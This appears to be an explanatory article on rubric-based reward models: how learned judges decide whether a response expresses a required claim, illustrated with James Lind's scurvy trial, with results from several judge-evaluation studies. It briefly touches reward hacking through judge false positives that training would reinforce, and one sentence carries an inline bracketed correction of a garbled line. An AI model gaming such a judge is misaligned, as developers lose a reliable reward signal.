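# How reliably learned reward models judge whether a response expresses a required claim

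## What does it mean for a response to express a required claim?

A reward model is a machine-learning model whose output serves as the reward while developers train another model. Many reward models today are large language models that judge whether a response states a required claim, which is a statement the response must make to earn credit. For example, a medical answer may need to advise seeking emergency care, and a history answer may need to name the person who ran an experiment and give the result. The quality of the trained model depends partly on how often these judgments are right.

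In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without these verdicts, because a short program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against a set of tests. A question like "How did sailors learn to prevent scurvy?" has no answer key, and many different answers to it would be good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in medicine and science the quality of an open-ended answer has several dimensions, such as correctness, completeness, relevance and safety. The older approach was to train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and have it give each response a single overall score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that such a score doesn't show why a response did well or badly.

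Developers therefore often attach a rubric to each prompt. A rubric is a weighted checklist of criteria, each of which is a yes-or-no requirement on the response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement and distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal proposition and the evaluator decides "whether" and not "how much". Required claims are the most common atomic criteria. The learned model that decides whether a response meets a criterion is called the judge, or in many papers the "verifier". In the usual arrangement, which *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally, the judge receives the prompt, the response and a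 single criterion, and returns True or False. The reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

The model being trained, called the policy, learns through reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy produces several responses; Zhang and colleagues sampled eight. The judge's verdicts determine each response's reward. The training algorithm compares these rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If all eight responses receive the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal. The policy receives no explanation of what the criterion meant; training makes whatever kind of text earned a verdict of "met" more common.

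A judge makes a false positive error when it marks a criterion as met although the response does not meet it, which in training makes text without the claim more likely. Marking a criterion as not met when the response does meet it is a false negative, and it makes text with the claim less likely. To count these errors, researchers need more reliable verdicts to compare with the judge's. Zhang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used three stronger models for this, though Mahmoud and colleagues stressed that their panel is a stronger reference and not ground truth. But the verdict of any panel, human or machine, can be right or wrong only if it is clear what counts as meeting the criterion, and this is unclear for some ordinary sentences.

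### Six responses about James Lind

Suppose a user asks how sailors learned to prevent scurvy, and one criterion in the rubric reads: "States that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy." Lind, a surgeon in the British navy, gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The six responses below are each cut down to the relevant sentence.

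| Response | Text | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | In 1747 James Lind ran a trial that found citrus fruit effective against scurvy. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs in 1747, and the two who ate oranges and lemons got better while the others stayed ill. | Yes |
| Topic only | James Lind's 1747 trial has an important place in the history of scurvy and citrus fruit. | No |
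| Denial | James Lind's 1747 trial did not find citrus fruit effective against scurvy. | No |
| Report | Some writers say that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy. | Disputed |
| Cook | James Cook's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy. | No |

A program that counted shared words would rank these examples almost backwards. The denial and the report reproduce nearly all of the criterion's wording, and the Cook sentence has one wrong name in it. The paraphrase, which deserves credit, shares the fewest words with the criterion and lacks "citrus", "effective" and "found". A judge therefore has to compare meanings, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for its own checking procedure, in which an answer can contain a required fact without sharing any words with it.

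A judge must make some inferences to compare meanings, but inference can also lead it to judge wrongly. To credit the paraphrase, the judge must infer "citrus fruit was effective" from "the two who ate oranges and lemons got better", a short step that the sentence itself supports. To credit the topic-only response, the judge must supply the trial's result from elsewhere, which a language model can easily do because Lind's result is in many books. Mahmoud and colleagues name two mistakes of this sort. In "inferred content", the judge credits a claim that the response never stated, and in "topical alignment", it checks only that the response is broadly about the right subject.

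Some researchers allow for partial expression. Pradeep and colleagues use three labels, for full, partial and no support. In their worked example, on African rulers' part in the Atlantic slave trade, the automatic labeller marked one answer as fully supporting the fact that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, but only partially supporting the exchange of slaves for firearms. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a grading scale on which 5 means perfect coverage and a merely topical reference gets 1. With a yes-or-no criterion, somebody has to decide whether a partly expressed claim counts as expressed, or the judge decides by default.

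A person can easily judge the denial. But yes-or-no scoring gives the denial and the topic-only response the same reward, since both are "not met", even though the denial misinforms readers and the topic-only response only leaves them uninformed. A rubric can fix this by adding a criterion with a negative weight, such as "Denies that citrus fruit helped". Dietz has a category of "avoid" items for the same purpose.

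The Cook response gets the year, the remedy and the outcome right but attributes them to the wrong man. This misattribution means the response fails, because the criterion is about Lind's trial. A marker who gave credit for "most of it" would be applying a different criterion. The Cook sentence would pass if the criterion were only "States that a 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy".

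The remaining case is "some writers say". A response asserts a claim when it puts the claim forward as true in its own voice, and mentions a claim whenever the claim's content appears, asserted or not. The "some writers say" sentence mentions the claim, as the denial does, but careful markers could disagree about whether it earns credit. One would refuse credit because the sentence would be accurate even if Lind had found nothing, as long as some writers said otherwise, whereas the plain statement would be false. Another would give credit because the user learns from the sentence what the trial is supposed to have shown, and attributing a historical fact to writers on history is normal practice and doesn't signal doubt. Context can settle the question. "Some writers say so, and the ship's records bear them out" asserts the claim, while "Some writers say so, but they exaggerate" does not.

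When a criterion begins with "States that", refusing credit to a response that only implies the claim seems somewhat more natural than giving it.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "For a criterion that begins 'States that', refusal seems the more natural verdict, but not by a wide margin."]

The rubric's author could make clear that a response must assert the claim itself by writing "States in its own voice that". Few criteria are this explicit, and without such wording the judge must guess how committed the response is to the claim. Linguists study this as speaker commitment.

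### Expression, truth and source support

Whether a response expresses a required claim depends on two texts, the response and the criterion. This question is easy to confuse with whether the claim is true, which depends on facts about the world, or whether a cited source supports it, which depends on the claim and the source.

Suppose the rubric's author mistakenly wrote 1757 instead of 1747. A response that gives 1757 meets the faulty criterion, and one that gives the correct year does not. A judge that marks the correct response "met" because its year is right is assessing truth, rather than whether the response expresses the required claim. The same habit leads it to credit the topic-only response because the required claim is true, even though the response doesn't state it. Required claims should be checked for truth when the rubric is written.

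Source support needs its own test, and Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They ask whether an ordinary hearer would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence being tested. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month in which his first solo album came out. It supports the sentence that he was 25 at the time, although it never states his age. They deliberately leave aside whether the source is right. They also interpret sentences in context, so "he was 25 years old" must first be expanded into a full statement about Harrison and the album. A judge of expression needs the same step whenever a response names Lind in one sentence and calls him "he" in the next.

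Whether a response asserts a claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the cited source supports it are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A response may state Lind's finding but cite a page about shipbuilding, in which case the claim is present and true but the source does not support it. Another may attribute the claim to "some writers" and cite a book whose author does make it. The source then supports the sentence, but it is still disputed whether the response itself asserts the claim.

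Evaluators sometimes combine the questions on purpose. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) assume that the documents in their collection are truthful, but give credit for a required fact only if the report cites a document that supports it. Under that rule, the plain statement about Lind would get no credit because it has no citation. Pradeep and colleagues check only whether the fact appears and leave citations to a separate evaluation, so scores from the two schemes mean different things.

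### Nuggets and summary content units

Judging whether a response expresses a required claim is a task older than large language models. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of systems that answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". Earlier evaluations had used questions with short factual answers, which an assessor could mark right or wrong, but a definition can be partly right. Voorhees therefore had the assessor list "information nuggets", each a fact that the assessor could mark as present in or absent from a response, and partial credit was based on a count of these decisions.

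For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital, meaning a good definition had to include them: his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. One system's response contained two of the three. Voorhees also saw that counting nuggets alone would give full marks on every question to a system that returned the entire document collection, so the pilot penalised length.

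Researchers on automatic summarisation arrived at a similar unit. Human judges in that field had been estimating what percentage of a passage's meaning a summary expressed, and they found it hard. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, by Nenkova and Passonneau, cites a finding that people agreed with their own earlier estimates only 82% of the time. It proposes summary content units instead. An annotator compares several human summaries of the same documents, groups the phrases that express the same content, and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In the paper's example, three summaries use "indicted" and one uses "accused" for the charge against two Libyans over the Lockerbie bombing, and all four count as the same unit. One of the four sentences doesn't name Lockerbie, but the annotators counted it because the rest of the summary made clear which charge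 it meant.

Most evaluators have written nuggets as short statements, like the Lind criterion, but Mayfield and colleagues write each one as a question with a list of acceptable answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose system *DoGMaTiQ* generates such questions automatically, argue that this form separates what the reader needs to know from the content that satisfies the need. If one document gives the Statue of Liberty's height as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, the question form yields one nugget with two acceptable answers, whereas statements would yield two nuggets and count the same fact twice. Mayfield and colleagues note that if "June" is acceptable and the true date is 26 June, the list must also include "26 June", so that the correct date can be distinguished from a wrong one such as "12 June".

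For the Lind criterion, the choice of question determines which errors are easy to see. The answer to "What did James Lind's 1747 trial find effective against scurvy?" is "citrus fruit". The Cook response contains those words, so a judge that checks only for them may accept it. The error is easier to see with "Whose 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy?", because the answer is "James Lind" and the Cook response gives another name. Neither question helps detect a response that only reports the claim as what "some writers say", since that response contains both answers.

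Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as opinion, not fact, and recommend that the person who wrote the topic also assess the responses. A human assessor who wrote the Lind criterion knows whether she meant to accept a report of what others say, while a learned judge can use only her wording. Dietz nonetheless thinks it is sound to share the work with a model, provided that people decide which information matters and the model only matches it against responses.

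Researchers developed these methods to compare systems, and a comparison averages over many questions, so some of the errors cancel. Pradeep and colleagues found that their automatic scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with the assessors far less on single topics. Reinforcement learning does less averaging, because it compares only a handful of responses to one prompt. If the Cook response gets credit and the paraphrase doesn't, that update pushes the policy towards Cook.

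## How does a learned judge reach its verdict?

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To turn such a model into a judge, a developer joins the prompt, the response and the criterion into one text, adds a question such as "Does the candidate response satisfy this criterion?", and chooses where in the model's computation to look for the answer. This choice can greatly affect the quality of the verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted verdicts from one small model in three ways. On a set of science questions, two of the methods gave nearly useless verdicts, and the third gave fairly good ones.

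### Four kinds of judge

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. The developer asks for "yes" or "no", or for a 1 or a 0, and a short program extracts the answer. Often the developer also asks for reasoning before the verdict. For the topic-only sentence about James Lind, the reasoning might list the name, the year and the subject, then state that the trial's result is missing. Each token the model produces depends on everything before it, so this reasoning helps determine the "no" that follows. The reasoning also takes most of the computation, because every token needs another pass through the network. Some outputs don't fit the requested format. Xie and colleagues tried Rubric-RM, a published model that picks the better of two responses, and could extract an answer from only 40% to 73% of its outputs, depending on the version and the dataset.

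A bare "yes" doesn't show how close the decision was. A developer can ask the judge to explain its verdict, but Willison (2026) points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a language model's justification for a decision is not guaranteed to be accurate. Checking the explanation against the response will sometimes catch a false positive, but it doesn't show whether the stated reason produced the verdict.

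A log-probability judge dispenses with the writing. The developer stops the model just before the answer and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A margin Δ above zero counts as "met". For a score between 0 and 1, the developer applies the logistic function, σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), which simplifies here to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, then Δ is log 3, about 1.1, and the soft score is 0.75. The method needs only one pass over the text and no parsing, and a near-tie gives a score near 0.5. However, the score doesn't reflect how much probability the model puts on anything other than the two words. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.75, even though the model then puts 96% of its probability on other continuations. The method also doesn't let the model reason before the verdict.

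A probe judge ignores the output words altogether. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. At the last token, that list holds much of what the model has computed about the whole text so far. Xie and colleagues take this list, h, and train a linear classifier on it:

p = σ(a·h + b)

The classifier multiplies each number in h by a coefficient from a, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum to a value p between 0 and 1. Training changes only a and b, leaving the language model frozen. It uses examples with known verdicts z (1 for met, 0 for not met) and minimises the binary cross-entropy, −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p). For a criterion that the response meets, this loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

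A probe takes about as much compute to run as a log-probability judge, but training it also requires labelled examples. The probe relies on a pattern in the hidden state that goes along with "met" in those examples. That pattern may track whether the response states the claim, or only something that tends to accompany the claim, such as a long and competent-looking answer, and p does not indicate which.

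Decision models are the newest kind of learned judge. The company TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes it as a model that returns structured decisions instead of generating text. A user supplies a text and asks yes-or-no questions about it, or requests a choice among fixed options or a score on a scale of described levels. The model returns only probabilities and confidence scores. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, lists rivals from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, all available by late October. OpenAI built its version with its GPT-6 Luna model, according to *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), and the company's guide, *Decisions*, lists scoring text against a rubric as one of the uses.

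These models are cheap. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, and Willison's *Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's price as 10 cents. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid about six cents to have Jev judge about 5,000 pairs of a response and a criterion. Three generative judges cost 29 to 325 times as much on the same pairs and were significantly more accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

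To its user, a decision model resembles a probe that someone else has already trained on questions in general rather than on one rubric format. It also reveals the least about how it reaches a verdict. Willison is uneasy about this because, if Jev marks a message as spam, the user gets a number and no hint of which part of the message produced it. Almeida advertises that Jev cannot hallucinate, which is true in the sense that it writes no text, but it could still return 0.95 for the sentence that credits James Cook with Lind's trial.

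When a judge returns a number, somebody must choose the threshold above which it counts as "met". The usual default is 0.5. In Saha's example, a model that looks for failures gives every failed case a score of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 misses every failure, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly. A developer can avoid the threshold during training by using the score itself in the reward, but then the scale matters, because a gap between 0.10 and 0.40 changes the reward much less than a gap between 0 and 1.

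### From verdicts to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the weighted sum of verdicts by the sum of the weights, so that rewards stay comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

This works as it stands when all the weights are positive. Many rubrics also contain unwanted items, which Gunjal and colleagues call pitfalls, and which often carry a negative weight. Take two required claims with weights 5 and 3 and an unwanted item with weight −2. The weights sum to 6, so a response that states both claims and avoids the fault would earn 8/6, or 1.33, an odd maximum. Gunjal and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both turn the unwanted item round: the judge decides whether the response avoids the fault, and avoiding it earns credit. If zⱼ is the verdict on criterion j, 1 or 0, and wⱼ is its weight, Xie and colleagues' reward is

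R = Σ |wⱼ| zⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|

and with a judge that returns soft scores, pⱼ takes the place of zⱼ.

To apply the formula to the scurvy prompt, suppose the response reads: "Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy, and the navy's later use of lemon juice is a well-known part of the story."

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy | 5 | Met | Met |
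| States that the navy began to issue lemon juice in 1795 | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids crediting Lind with the discovery of vitamin C | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The response mentions the navy's lemon juice but doesn't give the date. A false positive on the criterion that requires the date raises the reward from 0.7 to 1.0. If another of the policy's responses to the prompt does give the date, it also earns 1.0, and training no longer favours it over the incomplete one. If the judge instead gives soft scores, with 0.6 for the missing claim and 1 for each of the other two criteria, the reward is 0.88 and the fuller response keeps a small lead. The size of an error depends on the criterion's weight, so a false negative on the Lind criterion would have been worse, lowering the reward from 0.7 to 0.2.

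Converting the penalty for the unwanted item into a reward for its absence gives an empty response a score of 0.2, because such a response credits nobody with anything. This is harmless when the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, since the conversion adds 0.2 to every score.

A criterion's wording must match the sign of its weight, which is easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". Yet one of their example rubrics, about a patient with severe acidosis, has a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which describes the fault itself. Another, about the solubility of boric acid, has a pitfall worded as an instruction not to make a certain assumption. A verdict of "met" therefore counts against the acidosis answer but in favour of the boric acid answer. A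 program that treated both verdicts as avoidance would reward the acidosis answer for leaving out a safety warning, even though the judge had made no error.

The weights are also a matter of judgment. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into categories and set each category's weight by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

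### One criterion, the whole rubric, or one score

So far the judge has received one criterion at a time. This keeps the verdicts separate, but the model has to process the prompt and response again for every criterion. Each step of Xie and colleagues' training run used eight prompts with four responses each. With about seven and a half criteria per prompt, that required about 240 verdicts per step, and around 190,000 by the step at which they compared the results.

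With whole-rubric judging, the judge receives all the criteria at once and returns a verdict on each. Decision models normally work this way, since one request can carry many questions. Generative judges can do it too, but this saves less than one might expect from the number of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch reported that judging one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging whole rubrics, depending on the model. Verdicts given together may influence each other, as when a teacher who likes an essay's argument marks its spelling generously.

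The formula for the reward is the same in both cases. Gunjal and colleagues also tried another method, which they call implicit aggregation. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important and so on, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This method needs no numerical weights, and in their experiments it produced slightly better policies than the weighted sum. But the judge returns no verdicts on single criteria. If the response about Lind gets 8 out of 10, nobody can tell whether the judge credited the missing date or took a point off for it, so false positives and false negatives can't be counted. A developer who wants to know how often a judge wrongly credits a required claim has to ask for the verdicts separately.

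### A small judge trained on GPT-4o's verdicts

Developers had mostly used commercial models, or generative judges with at least 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Because so many verdicts were needed, Xie and colleagues wanted to know how small a judge could be. They took four models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used each as a generative judge, a log-probability judge and a probe judge.

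They built two datasets for this. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 questions from the science collection that Gunjal and colleagues published, with 6 to 11 criteria per question. Each question has two responses: the collection's reference answer and one written by Qwen3-4B. PointRubric has 1,042 prompts that are more general, each with two hard criteria of weight 3 and four softer ones of weight 1. Each prompt has four responses: one meant to satisfy the whole rubric, one meant to satisfy about half, one meant to fail it, and one that a small OpenAI model wrote without access to the rubric.

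PointRubric is probably the easier test. Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if the response meant to succeed got full marks and the one meant to fail got at most 3 out of 10. They specified that the failing response should seem authoritative but be irrelevant to the question. A judge can reject such a response just by checking its topic, but that check would not catch a response that is on topic and leaves out the claim.

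GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced the verdicts treated as correct, including 25,008 for PointRubric. It read the whole rubric at once and wrote a short justification before each verdict. To check these labels, a member of the research team marked 600 criteria across 100 PointRubric responses without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The two agreed on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned soft qualities such as completeness and clarity. This is reassuring about the labels for required claims, at least on PointRubric. A second model, GPT-5, checked the science labels by marking 100 responses, and it agreed with GPT-4o on about 85% of the criteria.

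The scores below are for questions that Xie and colleagues kept out of training. They are weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for the science set. The F1 score for "met" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "met" verdicts, FP the number of incorrect "met" verdicts and FN the number of incorrect "not met" verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". It penalizes a judge that always gives the same answer. If 60% of criteria are met, a judge that always returns "met" is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

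| Judge size (parameters) | PointRubric: generative | PointRubric: log-probability | PointRubric: probe | Science: generative | Science: log-probability | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

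The probe outperforms the generative judge at every size, and on the science set the smallest probe beats the largest generative judge by a wide margin. The 1.7-billion generative judge comes close to answering "met" every time. It was right on 59.1% of the science criteria, and false positives made up 33.7% of all its verdicts, against 4.2% for false negatives. One of these false positives is a clear case of the topic-only mistake. The question was how stars release energy, and the response was a single line about hydrogen turning into helium by nuclear fusion. The criterion also required the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The generative judge marked the criterion as met, and the probe did not. The probe's errors were fewer and more evenly split, with 6.7% false positives and 9.0% false negatives. In one false negative, it failed to credit a formula that the response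 had written out in full.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a small model's hidden states contain information about whether a criterion is met that its written verdicts don't reflect. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison also favours the probe. Only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 science questions, and only its threshold was tuned. They left the log-probability judge's threshold at zero, which penalises a model that tends towards "Yes" whatever the criterion. They also told the generative judges to write only a 0 or a 1, so the study can't show how well a small judge does when it reasons first.

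Fine-tuning the whole generative judge on GPT-4o's verdicts makes its comparison with the probe fairer. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's score from 0.518 to 0.902 on PointRubric, above the probe's. On the science set, the fine-tuned judge scored 0.708, well below the probe's 0.835. The comparison is still not quite equal, because the fine-tuning examples contained whole rubrics and the test used one criterion at a time.

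A probe trained in this way learns to predict the verdict that GPT-4o would give. Where GPT-4o credits a claim that the response doesn't state, the probe learns to credit it too. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84% of the science criteria, almost the same rate as GPT-5 in the check on the labels. This doesn't show that the probe judges as well as GPT-5, because GPT-5 had not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and some of its disagreements may be cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

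The probe's performance also depends on the kind of response it learned from. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families to the science test, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The original responses made up half of the enlarged test, so the probe presumably scored below 0.741 on the new ones. One possible cause is that some reference answers in the science collection are very short. The one on boric acid is a single sentence and leaves out most of what its rubric requires. A probe could score well on such a set partly by telling short answers from long ones. The untrained judges also scored lower on the enlarged test, though their drop was smaller, so the new responses may have been harder to judge.

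Copying requires few labels. With labels for only 100 questions, the probe reached 0.805. For the reward in their training run, Xie and colleagues fitted a new probe on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 to label.

That run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,600 science prompts. Other runs differed only in the judge. GPT-4o then scored each trained model's responses to 100 held-out prompts.

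| Judge that supplied the reward | Policy's score from GPT-4o | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6-billion probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7-billion probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4-billion probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8-billion probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8-billion generative judge | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The improvement over the untrained policy is large. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of responses, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe 72 times and the untrained one 6 times. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

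The probe-trained policy's lead over the policy trained with the generative judge, 0.643 to 0.594, is much less certain. The intervals overlap, there was one run per judge, and the blind comparison didn't include the generative judge's policy. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the probe had learned to copy GPT-4o's verdicts, so the policy trained with the probe had in effect been trained for that scorer. The difference in judging time is clearer. By the point of comparison, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe had used 2.3 hours of judging time and the generative judge 25. The total run times were closer, at just under 9 hours with the probe and a little over 11 with the generative judge, because judging is only part of the work and many verdicts can run in parallel.

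The 8-billion probe had the highest macro-F1 of any judge on the science set, but the policy trained with it was the weakest. Xie and colleagues examined four responses to each of eight prompts late in training. The 8-billion probe gave every response a reward above 0.95, and rewards within a prompt differed by less than 0.001 on average, so the training algorithm could barely distinguish the responses. The average spread under the 1.7-billion probe was about sixty times as wide. Xie and colleagues offer the narrow spread only as a possible explanation for the weak policy, and eight prompts are a small sample. One response from the policy trained with the 8-billion probe repeatedly printed the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it a score of zero.

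## How often do judges agree with people about a single criterion?

Xie and colleagues mostly scored their judges against another model, GPT-4o. Other researchers have compared judges with human labels for individual criteria. Their figures vary widely, partly because the studies use different statistics.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the human labels. Suppose people label 100 criteria and mark 20 as met and 80 as not met, which could easily happen with a weak policy and a demanding rubric. Judge A answers "not met" every time. Judge B correctly marks 16 of the 20 met criteria and 60 of the 80 unmet ones.

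| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Met criteria recognised | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unmet criteria rejected | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's κ | 0 | 0.42 |

Accuracy puts the useless judge ahead. Balanced accuracy corrects this by working out the success rate on met and unmet criteria separately and averaging the two:

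½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Here TN is the number of correct "not met" verdicts, and the other letters keep their earlier meanings. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of criteria. Judge B's macro-F1 is the average of its F1 scores, 0.57 for "met" and 0.83 for "not met". Cohen's κ is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if each marker gave the same proportion of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random.

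A judge with high balanced accuracy can still give a lot of undeserved credit when few criteria are met. If a judge is right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones, but only 10 criteria in 100 are met, it will correctly mark 9 as met and wrongly mark another 9 as met, so half of its "met" verdicts will be false positives.

### Research reports and coding sessions

The highest agreement comes from the RuVerBench benchmark. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 2,458 cases, each consisting of one output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 cases, the output is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843, it is a record of every command and result from an AI agent working on a programming task, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

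Two groups of annotators labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases (κ = 0.81), and the researchers then rechecked the disagreements against the evidence. Before the labelling, the researchers had dropped criteria that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. For instance, a requirement to give the "most up-to-date" figures can't be checked without a fixed date. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or unverifiable to keep.

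The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain. "Facts" is the category closest to required claims.

| Judge | Research reports | Of which "facts" | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
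| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | | 90.5 |

The best judge in each domain scores about the same as the human reference, which may overstate human accuracy. With only two possible labels, the final label had to match one of the two groups wherever they disagreed. If the labels they agreed on were left unchanged, the groups' average accuracy would be about 95% whether or not those labels were right. A mistake that both groups made would count as correct, and a judge that got the case right would be marked wrong.

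Comparing people with one another avoids this problem. In a small check in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled whether a response committed a given violation, with two annotators for each of 90 responses. Here too, the judge agreed with individual annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other, at 86.7% (κ = 0.71) compared with 88.9% (κ = 0.76).

Peng and colleagues read through the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. "Partial satisfaction" produces false positives because the judge accepts a response that meets only part of the criterion. For example, it might credit a response that mentions the navy's lemon juice without the required date. "Requirement expansion" produces false negatives because the judge adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording. A judge making this mistake would reject the paraphrase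 of Lind's trial for not using the word "citrus".

The mistakes each model tended to make depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding sessions, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but accepted near-matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked missing steps in coding sessions but was strict about facts and formatting in reports. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict on one kind of text will be strict on another.

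Instructions can change how strict a judge is, with unpredictable results. A prompt requiring that a criterion be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from a fifth of the benchmark, or roughly 170 coding cases, so some of the difference may be noise.

### Nuggets, expert reports and medical advice

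Agreement is lower in most other studies. Pradeep and colleagues compared GPT-4o with assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on answers from 45 entries in a 2024 evaluation of question-answering systems. The assessors edited nuggets drafted by GPT-4o for 36 topics and wrote the nuggets themselves for another 20. The assessor who prepared a topic's nuggets then marked the answers on that topic without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

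The main score in that evaluation counts a partly supported nugget as missing. On this basis, the published shares for the 36 topics work out roughly as follows:

| | Assessor: full support | Assessor: partial or none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: full support | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o: partial or none | 11.8% | 61.0% |

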